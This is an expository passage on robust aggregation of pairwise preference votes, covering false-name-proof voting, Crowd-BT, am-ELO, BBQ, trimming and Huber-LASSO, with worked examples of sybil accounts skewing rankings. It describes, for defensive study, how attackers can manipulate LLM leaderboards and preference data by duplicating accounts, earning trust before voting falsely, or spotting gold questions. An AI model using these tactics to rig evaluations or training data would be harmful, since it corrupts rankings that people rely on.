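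A designer can therefore check robustness before collecting votes by finding the smallest cut in the comparison graph, which is easy to compute. If c edges cross that cut, the strengths remain identifiable as long as the attacker corrupts fewer than c/2 edges in total. The smallest cut also shows where to add comparisons.

Random graphs do much better because they have no such bottlenecks. If each pair of items is independently connected with the same probability, and the graph is dense enough, identifiability has a sharp threshold at one quarter of corrupted edges per item. To exceed it, an attacker can divide the items into two equal groups and corrupt half of the edges between them. About half of each item's edges cross between the groups, so this attack corrupts about a quarter of each item's edges. Below a quarter, the attack fails however the items are divided, because items in the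 smaller group always have at least half their possible opponents in the other group.

The threshold describes when the data determine the answer, but computing that answer may still take too long. On sparse random graphs, Agarwal and colleagues' efficient filtering method is proven to work only at much lower rates of corruption. The threshold also assumes unlimited votes on each honest edge. With few votes, small changes are hard to distinguish from chance.

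Corrupting a quarter of the pairs is also very different from corrupting a quarter of the annotators. If 31% of annotators are false, as in the thirteen-annotator example, and ten randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair, the chance that a pair has no false votes is (9/13)^10, or 2.5%. Nearly every pair then counts as corrupted, although most votes on most pairs are honest. Agarwal and colleagues' condition suits attacks on a few chosen pairs. When false accounts vote throughout the data set, limits stated in terms of annotators are more informative.

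### Four accounts or four people

All these limits assume a fixed number of bad annotators or bad edges, but an attacker with sybils (fake accounts) can increase that number at will. If a rule treats all accounts alike, one person voting the same way from four accounts has the same effect as four people who agree.

Economists have studied whether a voting rule can at least remove the incentive to open extra accounts. In Bonifacio and Fioravanti's *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025), each voter ranks the alternatives without ties and the rule chooses one winner. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter gains by submitting extra copies of their own ranking, and it satisfies participation if no voter gains by abstaining.

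Together, false-name-proofness and participation imply that the winner can depend only on which rankings voters submit, not on how many voters submit each one. Suppose a voter submits an extra copy of their ballot. By false-name-proofness, the voter does not prefer the new winner to the old one. By participation, the owner of the extra ballot, who has the same preferences, does not prefer the old winner to the new one. Since the ranking has no ties, the winner must be the same.

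A voting rule is false-name-proof if no one gains by voting more than once, and it satisfies participation if no one gains by abstaining. If 99 people prefer A and one prefers B, a rule with both properties must choose as it would with one voter on each side. It then cannot satisfy neutrality, the equal treatment of alternatives. Swapping A and B leaves the same two ballots, so the winner must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can satisfy all three properties if voters may submit any ranking.

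Rules that use chance can satisfy all three, but with a serious drawback. Bonifacio and Fioravanti recount Conitzer's 2008 result on rules that also resist extra ballots with different rankings. The only such rules that are neutral, treat voters alike and satisfy participation pick an alternative at random with a fixed probability. Otherwise they draw two alternatives at random and choose the one that everybody prefers. If anybody disagrees, they toss a coin between the two, even when the majority is 99 to 1.

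More is possible when voters choose a set of items, such as the members of a committee. If voters may rank the sets in any way, Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that false-name-proofness and participation conflict with three other conditions: every set can win, the rule uses only each voter's favourite set, and it treats items alike. The conflict disappears if preferences are separable, meaning that a voter who likes an item always prefers a set with that item to the same set without it. One rule that then works includes an item if at least one voter wants it, and another includes it only if every voter does. A third lists each distinct favourite set once and includes an item if it appears in more than half of them. All three still ignore how many people share an opinion.

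The Bradley-Terry fit estimates scores instead of choosing a winner, so these theorems do not apply to it directly. Their central step still applies, because a fit that copies cannot change must ignore how many accounts have the same record. In the thirteen-annotator example, the nine honest annotators have only four distinct win counts for A (5, 6, 7 and 8). Keeping one account for each count leaves 26–14 from the honest annotators and 0–10 from the attacker. The total is 26–24, which puts A slightly ahead again with a gap of 0.080. But the rule discards five honest accounts and only three false ones.

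The attacker can also easily evade this rule by making the accounts differ. If the four accounts choose A 0, 1, 2 and 3 times, the rule keeps them all, the total becomes 32–48 and the gap falls to −0.405. Pooling the same votes would give 66–64 and a gap of 0.031, so ignoring exact copies does more harm than good here.

In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020), Meir, Shapiro and colleagues accept that no rule can distinguish sybils from honest people who vote. They aim instead to protect the status quo by adding imaginary votes for it. Suppose nine honest people and four sybils each cast one vote between the status quo, A, and an alternative, B, and four imaginary votes are added for A. B needs nine of the seventeen votes, so even with the support of all four sybils it needs five of the nine honest people. If the sybils vote for A instead, the honest people can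 still replace it, but only if all nine vote for B, which then wins nine to eight.

Meir and colleagues call the first protection safety and the second liveness. With a fifth sybil and a fifth imaginary vote, A would have ten votes and the honest people could never replace it. If everybody votes, both protections can hold only if sybils are fewer than a third of all accounts, and that limit is lower when some honest people don't vote. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out because extra accounts may still have some effect. The approach requires an upper limit on the number of sybils, which has to come from outside the votes, such as from identity checks or members vouching for one another.

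### Attackers and dissenters

In the example so far, the four accounts that always chose B belonged to an attacker, but four people who sincerely prefer B could have cast the same votes.

If everybody shared the gap of 0.693 suggested by the nine honest annotators' votes, an honest annotator would choose B ten times in a row with probability (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000. Four of the thirteen annotators did this, which cannot plausibly be a coincidence. Either these four accounts are dishonest or their owners have different preferences from the other nine, and the votes do not show which.

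Disagreement among annotators can be treated as error or as a real difference in what they want. Treating it as error assumes that each comparison has a right answer, which is reasonable when annotators judge which of two answers solves an equation. If they want different things, as when they judge which of two jokes is funnier, no single set of scores is right for all of them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training language models on human preferences as a kind of voting among annotators whose preferences differ in this way. They cite work showing that common training objectives act as particular voting rules, so developers who choose an objective may also be choosing a voting rule without realizing it. The most notable example is the Borda count, which scores an item by adding up how many others each voter ranks below it.

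The choice between pooling votes and counting people matters even when nobody cheats. If all thirteen annotators in the small example are sincere, the pooled fit still favours B, because B's four supporters chose it every time while A's eight supporters often chose B too. Counting people favours A. The two methods measure different things, so neither result is an error caused by bad data.

Datar and colleagues' guarantee depends on the first view. It assumes that all honest annotators share one set of scores, so anyone who votes by other scores counts as Byzantine, even if they are sincere. Agarwal and colleagues likewise assume one set of true strengths, so an edge that reflects a minority's taste counts as corrupted. Under these assumptions, recovering the true scores means removing the minority's influence. A method that relies on them could treat the votes of the speakers of Afro-Asiatic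 languages who ranked Grok-4 last on Arena much like an attack on Grok-4.

The results on false names allow every voter to have different preferences, so they do not assume a shared truth. But they provide no way to recognise a genuine dissenter. An operator who keeps all unusual accounts protects real minorities but also gives attackers a group to imitate.

### What trusted labels add

Since the votes can support several explanations equally well, a method could report all of them. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this approach, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that a share α of the data comes from the source of interest and make no assumption about the rest. The method must return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, even if α is far below one half.

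This can work because false data either resemble the honest data and do little harm, or differ enough to form a separate group. There can be only about 1/α separate groups as large as the honest one. For the eighteen accounts with opposite preferences, the list would contain two gaps, 0.693 and −0.693. The method does not require knowing which group is honest. Charikar and colleagues point out that one can treat any component of a mixed population as the real data and the others as false. A list can therefore preserve a minority's scores that a single answer would suppress.

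With a few trusted votes, one can then choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and note that about log m trusted data points should be enough to choose among m answers. Suppose the operator of the eighteen-account poll obtains 21 votes from people known to be honest, who choose A two times out of three on average. The majority of these votes indicates the right gap with probability 94%. On their own, the 21 votes would estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.46. If the operator uses them only to choose a group, the estimate comes from that group's 90 votes and has a standard error of 0.224.

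The general guarantees are much weaker than this example suggests, because attackers need not mirror the honest group. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues bound the error by roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data and α, the honest fraction, is at most one half. One annotator's ten votes estimate the gap between A and B with a standard error of about 0.67. If half the accounts were honest, the bound would be about 0.95 before constant factors, which is larger than the gap. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes this inaccuracy as a general problem. Earlier methods produced only rough lists, so answers selected with trusted data were rough too, and the best achievable accuracy in the semi-verified model was still an open question.

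*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves a related result for crowdsourced ratings. Workers rate randomly assigned items on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unknown share α of the workers is reliable. The manager also rates some randomly chosen items after the workers have finished, so dishonest workers cannot adapt to those ratings. The goal is to select a fraction β of the items with an average quality at most ε below that of the best possible selection of that size.

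Reliable workers roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group. In principle, the manager could find every group of that size, compare each with a few personal ratings and keep the one that agrees best. But two workers seldom rate the same items, so Steinhardt and colleagues first fill in the missing ratings, using the fact that reliable workers have nearly the same favourites. If most workers are dishonest, the manager's ratings are essential, because dishonest workers could copy the reliable ones with the items shuffled, much as the nine false accounts did with A and B.

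When there are as many items as workers, the number of ratings each person must give does not grow with the number of workers. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the manager must give 1/(βε²) ratings and each worker 1/(βα³ε⁴). With half the workers reliable and both β and ε at 0.1, that is 1,000 ratings for the manager and 800,000 for each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary. The result shows that recovery can be possible even when most workers are dishonest, but it is no guide to how many ratings to buy. It also applies only to ratings, so pairwise votes would need a separate analysis.

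Who counts as a dissenter depends on whose labels the operator trusts. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable workers as those who roughly agree with the manager, so a sincere worker whose taste differs from the manager's counts as unreliable. In the eighteen-account example, if the operator had taken the 21 trusted votes from honest people who prefer B, the same procedure would most likely have returned a gap of −0.693.

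## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Most preference datasets contain no trusted votes, though a few can be enough to identify which group of annotators to follow. Without them, a method can still estimate each annotator's reliability from how well that annotator agrees with the rest, and then give reliable annotators more weight.

Weighting annotators by reliability also makes the scores more precise when annotators differ in skill. Suppose the items are closely matched and half the annotators respond to a difference in quality three times as strongly as the other half. The best weights are then in the ratio three to one, and the pooled fit, which weights everybody equally, is only 0.8 times as efficient. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if at least two annotators differ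 in reliability, estimating the reliabilities along with the scores gives a strictly smaller large-sample variance than ignoring the differences. The proof assumes that votes are independent and that the model of the annotators is correct. Copied votes violate the first assumption, and attackers usually violate the second.

### Two models of an unreliable annotator

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gives each annotator k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1. With probability η_k the annotator reports a preference drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise reports the opposite:

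P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i).

An annotator with η_k = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with η_k = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η_k = 0 reverses every preference. When two items are closely matched, a vote's influence on the estimated gap between them is 2η_k − 1 times its influence in the pooled fit. The influence is halved at η_k = 0.75 and is zero at η_k = 0.5. At η_k = 0 it has full strength in the opposite direction, so the fit counts a vote for B as a vote for A.

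The other common model gives each annotator a slope θ_k:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(θ_k(s_i − s_j)).

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to rank language models. An annotator with a large slope notices small differences in quality, one with a slope of zero guesses, and one with a negative slope tends to vote against the consensus. Liu and colleagues prove that if two annotators judged the same comparisons, the one with the higher slope agrees more closely with the fitted ranking. The slope therefore measures agreement with the consensus, which is the same as accuracy only when the consensus is right.

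The mixture model suits annotators who sometimes click carelessly, however easy the question, while the slope model suits those who have trouble only with close calls. For example, an annotator with η = 0.9 and one with a slope of 0.79 both choose the better item 63% of the time when the gap is 0.693. When the gap is 4, the first still picks the worse item 11% of the time, and the second only 4%.

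### Fitting scores and reliabilities together

Crowd-BT alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each annotator's reliability, η_k. It starts by setting every η_k to 1, so its first set of scores is the pooled fit. It then holds the scores fixed and estimates each η_k from how often the annotator chose the favourite. Next, it holds the reliabilities fixed and refits the scores, using a weighted version of the ordinary fit. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. To keep the scores finite, Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that has won once and lost once against every real item, and give these results a small weight.

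Am-ELO updates the scores s and the annotator reliabilities θ together by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. When annotator k votes between i and j with residual y − p, the vote adds θ_k(y − p) to the derivative with respect to s_i and (s_i − s_j)(y − p) to the derivative with respect to θ_k. Each vote therefore pushes θ_k up if the annotator chose the item with the higher current score, and down if they chose the one with the lower score.

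Neither procedure is certain to find the best fit, because the joint likelihood, unlike the ordinary one, can have several peaks. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a model called BBQ whose steps at least never make the fit worse. Rater r judges by the Bradley-Terry model with probability q_r and tosses a coin otherwise:

P(r prefers i to j) = q_r σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_r)/2.

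BBQ's model is Crowd-BT with η restricted to between one half and one, so it can give a rater's votes zero weight but never reverses them.

BBQ uses expectation–maximisation because it can't observe whether each vote was a judgement or a coin toss. The first step computes the probability that each vote was a judgement. Suppose a rater has a quality of 0.8 and A currently has a two-thirds chance of beating B. A vote for A was a judgement with probability 0.8 × 0.667 / (0.8 × 0.667 + 0.1) = 0.84, and a vote for B with probability 0.73. The second step sets each rater's quality to the average of these probabilities over the rater's votes. A rater who chose A seven times out of ten rises to 0.81, while one who always chose B drops to 0.73. BBQ then updates the scores with one step of Zermelo's algorithm, weighting each vote by its probability of being a judgement, and repeats the cycle. Prior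 distributions on the qualities and strengths stabilise the estimates when a rater has cast few votes.

### Tests with careless and reversed annotators

On real data from paid annotators, the gains in overall accuracy have been modest. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two documents was harder to read and collected 12,728 judgements, at most 40 per person. With the imaginary results weighted at 1, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly and the pooled fit 68.2%. A version of the slope model reached 68.6%. The annotators were fairly good to begin with, and Crowd-BT's estimates put about half of them at perfect reliability.

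Weighting makes more difference when the raters are poor and only first place matters. Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters in a study of 28 image-compression models and counted how often each method put the right model first. Among raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens, BBQ succeeded in 99.9% of the resamples and a Bradley-Terry fit without rater quality in 98.9%. Among raters without such checks, the figures were 61.4% and 23.6%. The methods' full rankings barely differed in quality, even among the unchecked raters. A company that sells this kind of evaluation funded the study and employed two of the researchers, though the data are public.

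Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to an attack. They took 33,000 votes that Chatbot Arena had collected from 13,000 internet addresses in 2023 and dropped every annotator with fewer than 50 votes, which left 42 annotators, 20 models and 4,321 votes. On the unaltered votes, am-ELO predicted results only slightly better than a maximum-likelihood fit without slopes, scoring 0.758 against 0.750 on a standard measure of how well a method separates wins from losses.

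They then corrupted the votes of up to half the annotators in four ways. "Flip" reversed every win and loss, "equal" turned every vote into a tie, "random" turned each win into either a tie or a loss, and "mixed" chose among the three for each vote. "Equal" hardly affected any method. In the other three tests, am-ELO's rankings disagreed with the original rankings about 30% as much as the rankings from the fits without slopes did. Treating annotators with negative slopes as corrupted scored about 90% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A slightly higher threshold raised this to 95%.

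These results are strong, but the tests used a kind of corruption that suits the method, since a negative slope describes a reversed annotator exactly. Even the "random" test partly reverses votes, because it always changes a win to another outcome. The corrupted annotators also kept their own sets of comparisons and made their own original choices, so they did not coordinate to promote one model. None of the tests included copied accounts or attackers who first built a good record.

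### Attackers who answer in reverse

If attackers really do reverse their answers, one can correct the totals without knowing who they are. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, study votes of which a share η comes from faithful voters and the rest from voters who follow the same model with the strengths inverted. The expected share of votes that i wins against j is ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If Y is the observed share and η is known, solving for p gives

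p ≈ (Y − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1).

Suppose the attacker's four accounts in the thirteen-annotator example reversed the honest two-to-one preference. A would receive about 13 of their 40 votes, and 56% of all 130. With η = 9/13, the formula turns 56% back into 67%, the honest share. In the example, however, the four accounts always choose B, which is more extreme than a reversal. A's share is then 46%, and the formula lowers it to 40%, moving the gap from −0.154 to −0.405, further from the truth.

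The correction also magnifies chance variation. Suh and colleagues use the corrected shares in a spectral estimator, improve each score by maximum likelihood and select the top K of n items. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to

n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²),

where Δ is the difference in strength between the last item selected and the first one left out, relative to the largest strength. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. Compared with faithful voters only, the requirement is 1.6 times as large when a tenth of the votes are reversed and 25 times as large when 40% are. If those 40% were coin tosses, it would be only 2.8 times as large.

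When η is unknown, the method estimates it from the correlation between a voter's answers to different questions. Suppose faithful voters prefer A to B and C to D, each two times out of three. A faithful voter chooses both favourites or both underdogs with probability 5/9. A reversed voter does so equally often, because reversing both answers doesn't change whether they match. The match rate therefore depends on how strong the preferences are, but not on how many voters are reversed. Comparing that strength with A's overall share of 56% gives η = 9/13.

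Suh and colleagues do this for many questions at once with a tensor decomposition, which recovers η from the frequencies of pairs and triples of answers. Their bound on the number of comparisons needed now contains (2η − 1)⁴ Δ⁴ instead of (2η − 1)² Δ², and another factor of log n. They leave open whether any method could avoid this increase.

Even this method cannot say which group is faithful, so Suh and colleagues assume that η is above one half.

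### Which way up the ranking goes

In every model that allows reversed votes, a ranking and its reverse can fit the data equally well. In Crowd-BT, changing the sign of every score and replacing each η_k with 1 − η_k swaps the two terms in the probability and leaves the likelihood unchanged. In am-ELO, changing the sign of every score and every slope also leaves the likelihood unchanged. When Liu and colleagues fitted am-ELO from five random starting points without a rule to fix the sign, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its reverse.

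Crowd-BT starts from the pooled fit, which determines the sign of its final estimates. Chen and colleagues show the result in simulations with 100 items and 100 annotators, where each of 400 pairs received ten votes. The table gives the share of item pairs in the correct order. In the last column, the starting reliabilities came from each annotator's answers to five gold questions, whose correct answers were known.

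| Average reliability η | Pooled fit | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

At an average reliability of one half, the pooled fit happened to be slightly better than chance, and Crowd-BT turned that small advantage into a good ranking. At one third, the pooled ranking was already nearly reversed, and Crowd-BT pushed it closer to a full reversal.

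In the thirteen-annotator example, Crowd-BT fails from its usual starting point even though most annotators are honest. The pooled fit gives A a 46% chance of beating B, so the model's probability that an annotator chooses A ranges from 54% at η_k = 0 to 46% at η_k = 1. Eight honest annotators chose A more than 54% of the time, so they get a reliability of 0. The ninth, who chose each item five times, gets 0.5, and the four attackers get 1. The next fit therefore reverses the eight honest annotators' votes, turning 55–25 in favour of A into 25–55. The attackers add forty votes for B, and A's score minus B's falls from −0.154 to ln(25/95) = −1.34. Further rounds widen this gap until the penalty on large scores stops it from growing.

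Am-ELO fixes the sign by requiring the slopes to add up to one, which Liu and colleagues justify by assuming that most annotators vote responsibly. But the sum depends on the sizes of the slopes, not just on how many are positive. With only two items, the votes determine only the product of each annotator's slope and the gap. This product is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator chooses A. Adding half a vote to each side of every record, to avoid infinite values, makes the product −3.04 for each attacker and between 0 and 1.22 for the honest annotators. The thirteen products add up to −6.34, so the gap must also be −6.34 if the slopes add up to one. B then comes first again, each attacker gets a slope of 0.48, and eight of the nine honest annotators get negative slopes. Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding annotators with negative slopes, and excluding them here would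 remove almost all the honest ones.

BBQ has no sign ambiguity, because it never counts a vote backwards, but it reaches the same answer. If A is better, the best it can do with the attackers is to call them guessers. That lowers the log-likelihood by 27.7, compared with giving each annotator a separate probability that matches the record exactly. If B is better, the honest annotators become the guessers, which costs only 6.9. Without priors, the likelihood thus favours B by a wide margin. Even one unanimous account would make the two explanations equally good, although the pooled fit needs three such accounts for a tie. (In that case a fit that starts from equal qualities would stay on A's side, because the pooled totals would still favour A.)

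This happens because predictable votes raise the likelihood more. Compared with a coin toss, a model that fits an annotator who always votes the same way gains 0.693 per vote in log-likelihood, while one that fits a two-to-one preference gains 0.057. A program that always votes for B can therefore add more to the likelihood per vote than honest people judging close questions, who disagree with one another and with themselves.

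Consistency is a doubtful measure of quality among sincere annotators too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent answers to a different question from the one intended. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. A change this large means that choosing whom to count as reliable is partly choosing what counts as harmful, even though some of the removed answers may well have been meaningless.

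### Copies confirm one another

Copied annotators agree perfectly, so a method that estimates reliability from agreement gives them extra weight, even when nobody intends an attack. Suppose nine annotators judge many separate pairs, one item in each pair is clearly better, and each annotator is right two times out of three. A majority vote among the nine is right 86% of the time. If someone then adds four copies of one annotator's votes by mistake, five of the thirteen accounts always vote together, and the majority is right only 73% of the time.

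Reweighting makes this worse. Each of the five identical accounts agrees with the majority 93% of the time, because together they need only two of the other eight annotators to form a majority. Each of those eight agrees with the majority 61% of the time. If these rates are used as the reliabilities η, each vote should be weighted in proportion to ln(η/(1 − η)), the log odds that it is right. The weights are then 2.64 for each identical account and 0.44 for each of the others. The five have a combined weight of 13.2 and the other eight have 3.5, so the five decide every pair. In the next round they look perfectly reliable, and the result is right 67% of the time, no better than the single annotator they duplicate.

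This is a simplified version of the alternating fit, with each pair decided separately. In a full Bradley-Terry fit, votes on other pairs also affect each score, which can slow the process. Copies still pull the scores towards their own votes and then look more accurate because they agree with those scores. Several near-identical AI judges under different names could do this to a panel, since they share mistakes. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that BBQ assumes independent votes, and their tests include no duplicated raters.

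### Earning weight before using it

An attacker can also gain weight by voting correctly on comparisons whose results do not matter to the attack. Each account gets one reliability estimate for all its votes, so a good record on other items also raises the weight of its false votes. An account that casts 90 correct votes on clear comparisons and then 10 false ones on the pair it is targeting has an estimated reliability of 0.9, which gives each of its votes a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. An honest annotator who is right two times out of three has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69.

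Suppose nine such honest annotators each vote once on the pair, six for A and three for B. Their net weight for A is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08, and a single false vote from the trusted account outweighs it. With equal weights, the attacker would need four accounts to win.

On a public leaderboard that weighted voters by estimated reliability, an attacker who could recognise the models could earn a high weight by voting for the higher-ranked one each time. These votes would look more reliable than honest ones, because honest visitors sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer. The attacker has to cast many extra votes, and any correct ones improve the ranking a little. But they help mainly with comparisons that were already clear, while the attacker's false votes affect a close comparison.

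Re-estimating reliability over recent votes would detect a sudden change in an annotator's behaviour, but not an attacker who mixes good and false votes throughout. One could also estimate reliability separately for each subject or group of models, but each estimate would rest on fewer votes. Methods that assess each vote separately don't carry trust from one vote to the next, but they have other weaknesses.

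### Priors, gold questions and capped weights

The votes alone do not settle who is reliable, so each remedy has to add an assumption or outside information. A prior can express the belief that most annotators are good. Chen and colleagues use a Beta(2, 1) distribution, with mean two thirds, to simulate a crowd of mostly good annotators with some spammers and malicious ones. If the difference between A and B is large enough for reliability alone to explain the disagreements, applying that prior to the thirteen annotators gives odds of about 74 to 1 that B is better. A more optimistic prior, Beta(10, 1), raises the odds to nearly eight million to one. Under such a prior, eight mediocre annotators who lean the wrong way are more probable than four who are always wrong.

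A prior that describes the attack has the opposite effect. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of being right two times out of three and a 30% chance of always being wrong. The votes then overwhelmingly favour A, because an ordinary annotator would be unlikely to choose the same item ten times out of ten. If the attacker responded by making the four accounts choose B only two times out of three, the pooled votes would favour A by about 73 to 57, and the attack would still fail. Such a prior helps by forcing attackers to vote less extremely, provided the operator has guessed roughly how honest annotators behave.

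Gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, supply outside information. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, five per annotator raised accuracy from 0.109 to 0.897 when the average reliability was one third. Five answers give little information about any one annotator, since someone who is right two times out of three will get most of them wrong about 21% of the time. But the answers from all annotators together show whether the ranking is reversed. If the four attackers in the example answered the gold questions wrongly, Crowd-BT would put A first.

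If they recognised the gold questions and answered them correctly, B would win as before. Gold questions must therefore look like ordinary ones, which is difficult on a site where visitors write their own prompts. Gold questions also need right answers, so they are of little use for matters of taste. When no experts are available, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% agree, but an attacker with enough accounts could create such pairs.

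An attacker who wants B to win could also fail the gold questions on purpose and then vote for A, since Crowd-BT would give those votes negative weight and count them for B. Setting negative weights to zero, as BBQ in effect does, prevents this. It discards the information in votes that really are reversed, such as those of an annotator who misunderstood the instructions, but that loss seems small compared with the risk.

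Capping weights reduces the reward for building up trust. A reliability cap of 0.8 lowers the weight of the account with 90 good votes from 2.20 to 1.39. That account can no longer overturn the nine honest votes on its own, but two such accounts can. Lowering the cap gives more protection but loses more of the precision that weighting was meant to add. A cap also cannot remove the influence that false accounts would have with equal weights. In the thirteen-annotator example, equal weights bring back the pooled fit, with B ahead.

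### Counting opinions without weights

Some of the benefits of modelling differences between annotators do not require estimating anyone's reliability. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the ranking that agrees with as many of the raters' pairwise preferences as possible. This maximum-score approach uses only the direction of each preference. It assumes that raters are independent and that each is more likely to prefer the better of two items, by a margin that may differ between raters and pairs. Under these assumptions and with enough comparisons, the share of item pairs in the wrong order tends to zero.

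In a simulation with 100 items, Zhang and Chen drew the better item's chance of winning each comparison at random between 55% and 95%, regardless of how far apart the two items were in the ranking. Their maximum-score method put 2.3% of item pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.4% for the Bradley-Terry fit. When the Bradley-Terry model was true, the maximum-score method got 6.5% wrong and Bradley-Terry 3.8%. The maximum-score method did better in the first case because it doesn't assume that items further apart in the ranking produce more lopsided results. This doesn't show that it resists bad raters, because every simulated rater was more likely than not to pick the better item. The method also gives no scores, and because finding the best ranking is NP-hard, its search may miss the best one.

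Attackers violate the assumption about raters, but the method may still work if there are only a few of them. With one opinion per annotator, A leads eight to four in the thirteen-annotator example. Being unanimous doesn't help the four false accounts, but adding four more would produce a tie.

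## Discounting or trimming votes that fit badly

Some methods assess each vote separately, so they work on data without annotator labels, such as Arena's public votes. Most of these methods fit the scores, then remove, discount or reverse the votes that are improbable under that fit. Others apply one correction to every vote. The main difficulty is that the first fit already includes the false votes.

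### Trimmed likelihood

The simplest method is to keep only the h votes that fit best. The trimmed likelihood chooses the scores s and a set H of h votes together, so as to

maximise Σ over votes v in H of ln p_v(s),

where p_v(s) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded result of vote v. Trying every possible set would take too long. In practice one fits the scores to all the votes, drops the least probable ones, refits, and repeats until the set stops changing. No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may stop at a set that is not the best.

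Trimming works in the small example if the attacker has only one or two accounts. With one account, the votes are 60–40, and dropping the ten least probable removes ten votes for B, which restores the honest totals of 60–30 and the gap of 0.693. Some of the dropped votes may be honest, but this doesn't change the fit, because all votes for B on a single pair have the same effect. With two accounts, the votes are 60–50, and dropping twenty restores the honest gap.

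With all four accounts, trimming makes matters worse. Suppose the operator even knows that exactly 40 of the 130 votes are false. Taking them all from one side leaves one of two results:

| Votes removed | Votes left for A–B | Fitted gap | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for B | 60–30 | 0.693 | −57.3 |
| 40 for A | 20–70 | −1.253 | −47.7 |

The second result has a higher likelihood than the first, and a higher likelihood than removing some votes from each side. The step-by-step procedure also ends at the second result. The pooled fit puts B slightly ahead, which makes votes for A less probable, so the procedure drops forty of them. This increases B's lead from 0.154 to 1.253 and leaves all forty false votes in the data.

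With three false accounts, the pooled votes are tied at 60–60, and dropping thirty votes from either side gives the same likelihood. On a single pair, trimming can only widen the lead of the item already ahead, so it reduces the damage from an attack that has not yet reversed the order and increases the damage from one that has.

Trimming also distorts honest data. If A has a two-thirds chance of beating B, one honest vote in three should go to B, so these votes are not outliers in the sense used in many statistical problems, where an outlier is a value the model makes almost impossible. If 90 honest votes split 60–30, dropping a tenth of them removes nine votes for B, which leaves 60–21 and raises the fitted gap from 0.693 to 1.050. The result also depends heavily on how many votes are dropped. If an operator trims forty votes because they expect forty false ones, but the attacker has cast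 only ten for B, trimming removes every vote for B and the fitted gap becomes infinite.

On a leaderboard, the least probable votes are those in which a leading model lost to a much weaker one. Huang and colleagues changed the leader on Chatbot Arena data by removing two such votes. An operator who routinely trimmed upsets could also change the order of closely matched models, even without an attack. If the data contain cycles, the winner can depend on which votes are dropped. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, dropping a different result puts a different item first. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes how removing selected comparisons can make any candidate the winner.

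### An outlier term for every vote

Instead of deciding in advance how many votes to drop, one can give each vote its own error term and let the fit determine which terms are needed. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, do this for a least-squares method called HodgeRank. In its simplest form, a vote between i and j has the value Y = 1 if i wins and −1 if j wins, and the method looks for scores whose differences are close to these values. Xu and colleagues add an outlier term γ for each vote and minimise

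Σ over votes of [ ½(Y − (s_i − s_j) − γ)² + λ|γ| ].

The penalty λ|γ| comes from the lasso, a standard method for keeping most of a model's coefficients at exactly zero. For given scores, γ is zero if the residual Y − (s_i − s_j) is no larger than λ in size. Otherwise γ absorbs the excess, which caps each vote's pull on the scores at λ. The resulting scores are the same as with Huber's loss, a classic robust loss that grows quadratically for small residuals but only linearly for large ones. Xu and colleagues call the combination Huber-LASSO.

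For votes with only two possible results, the suggested value is λ = 1. In the thirteen-annotator example, ordinary least squares gives a gap of (60 − 70)/130 = −0.077 on this scale. The residuals are 1.077 for votes for A and −0.923 for votes for B, so all sixty votes for A and no votes for B count as outliers. The fitted gap then moves to −0.143, further in B's favour.

The lasso penalty biases the estimates. Xu and colleagues note that dropping the outliers and refitting can remove this bias if the outliers are correctly identified. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) also recommends least squares on the comparisons that remain after outlier removal. In the small example, however, dropping the outliers would remove every vote for A.

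The method has more information to use when there are many items. Any set of votes can be split into a part that some set of scores reproduces exactly and a remainder that no scores can reproduce. The remainder consists of cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Two opposite votes on the same pair form the shortest cycle. Xu and colleagues show that the estimated outlier terms depend only on this remainder. False votes that have the same effect as a change in scores therefore go undetected and shift the estimated scores.

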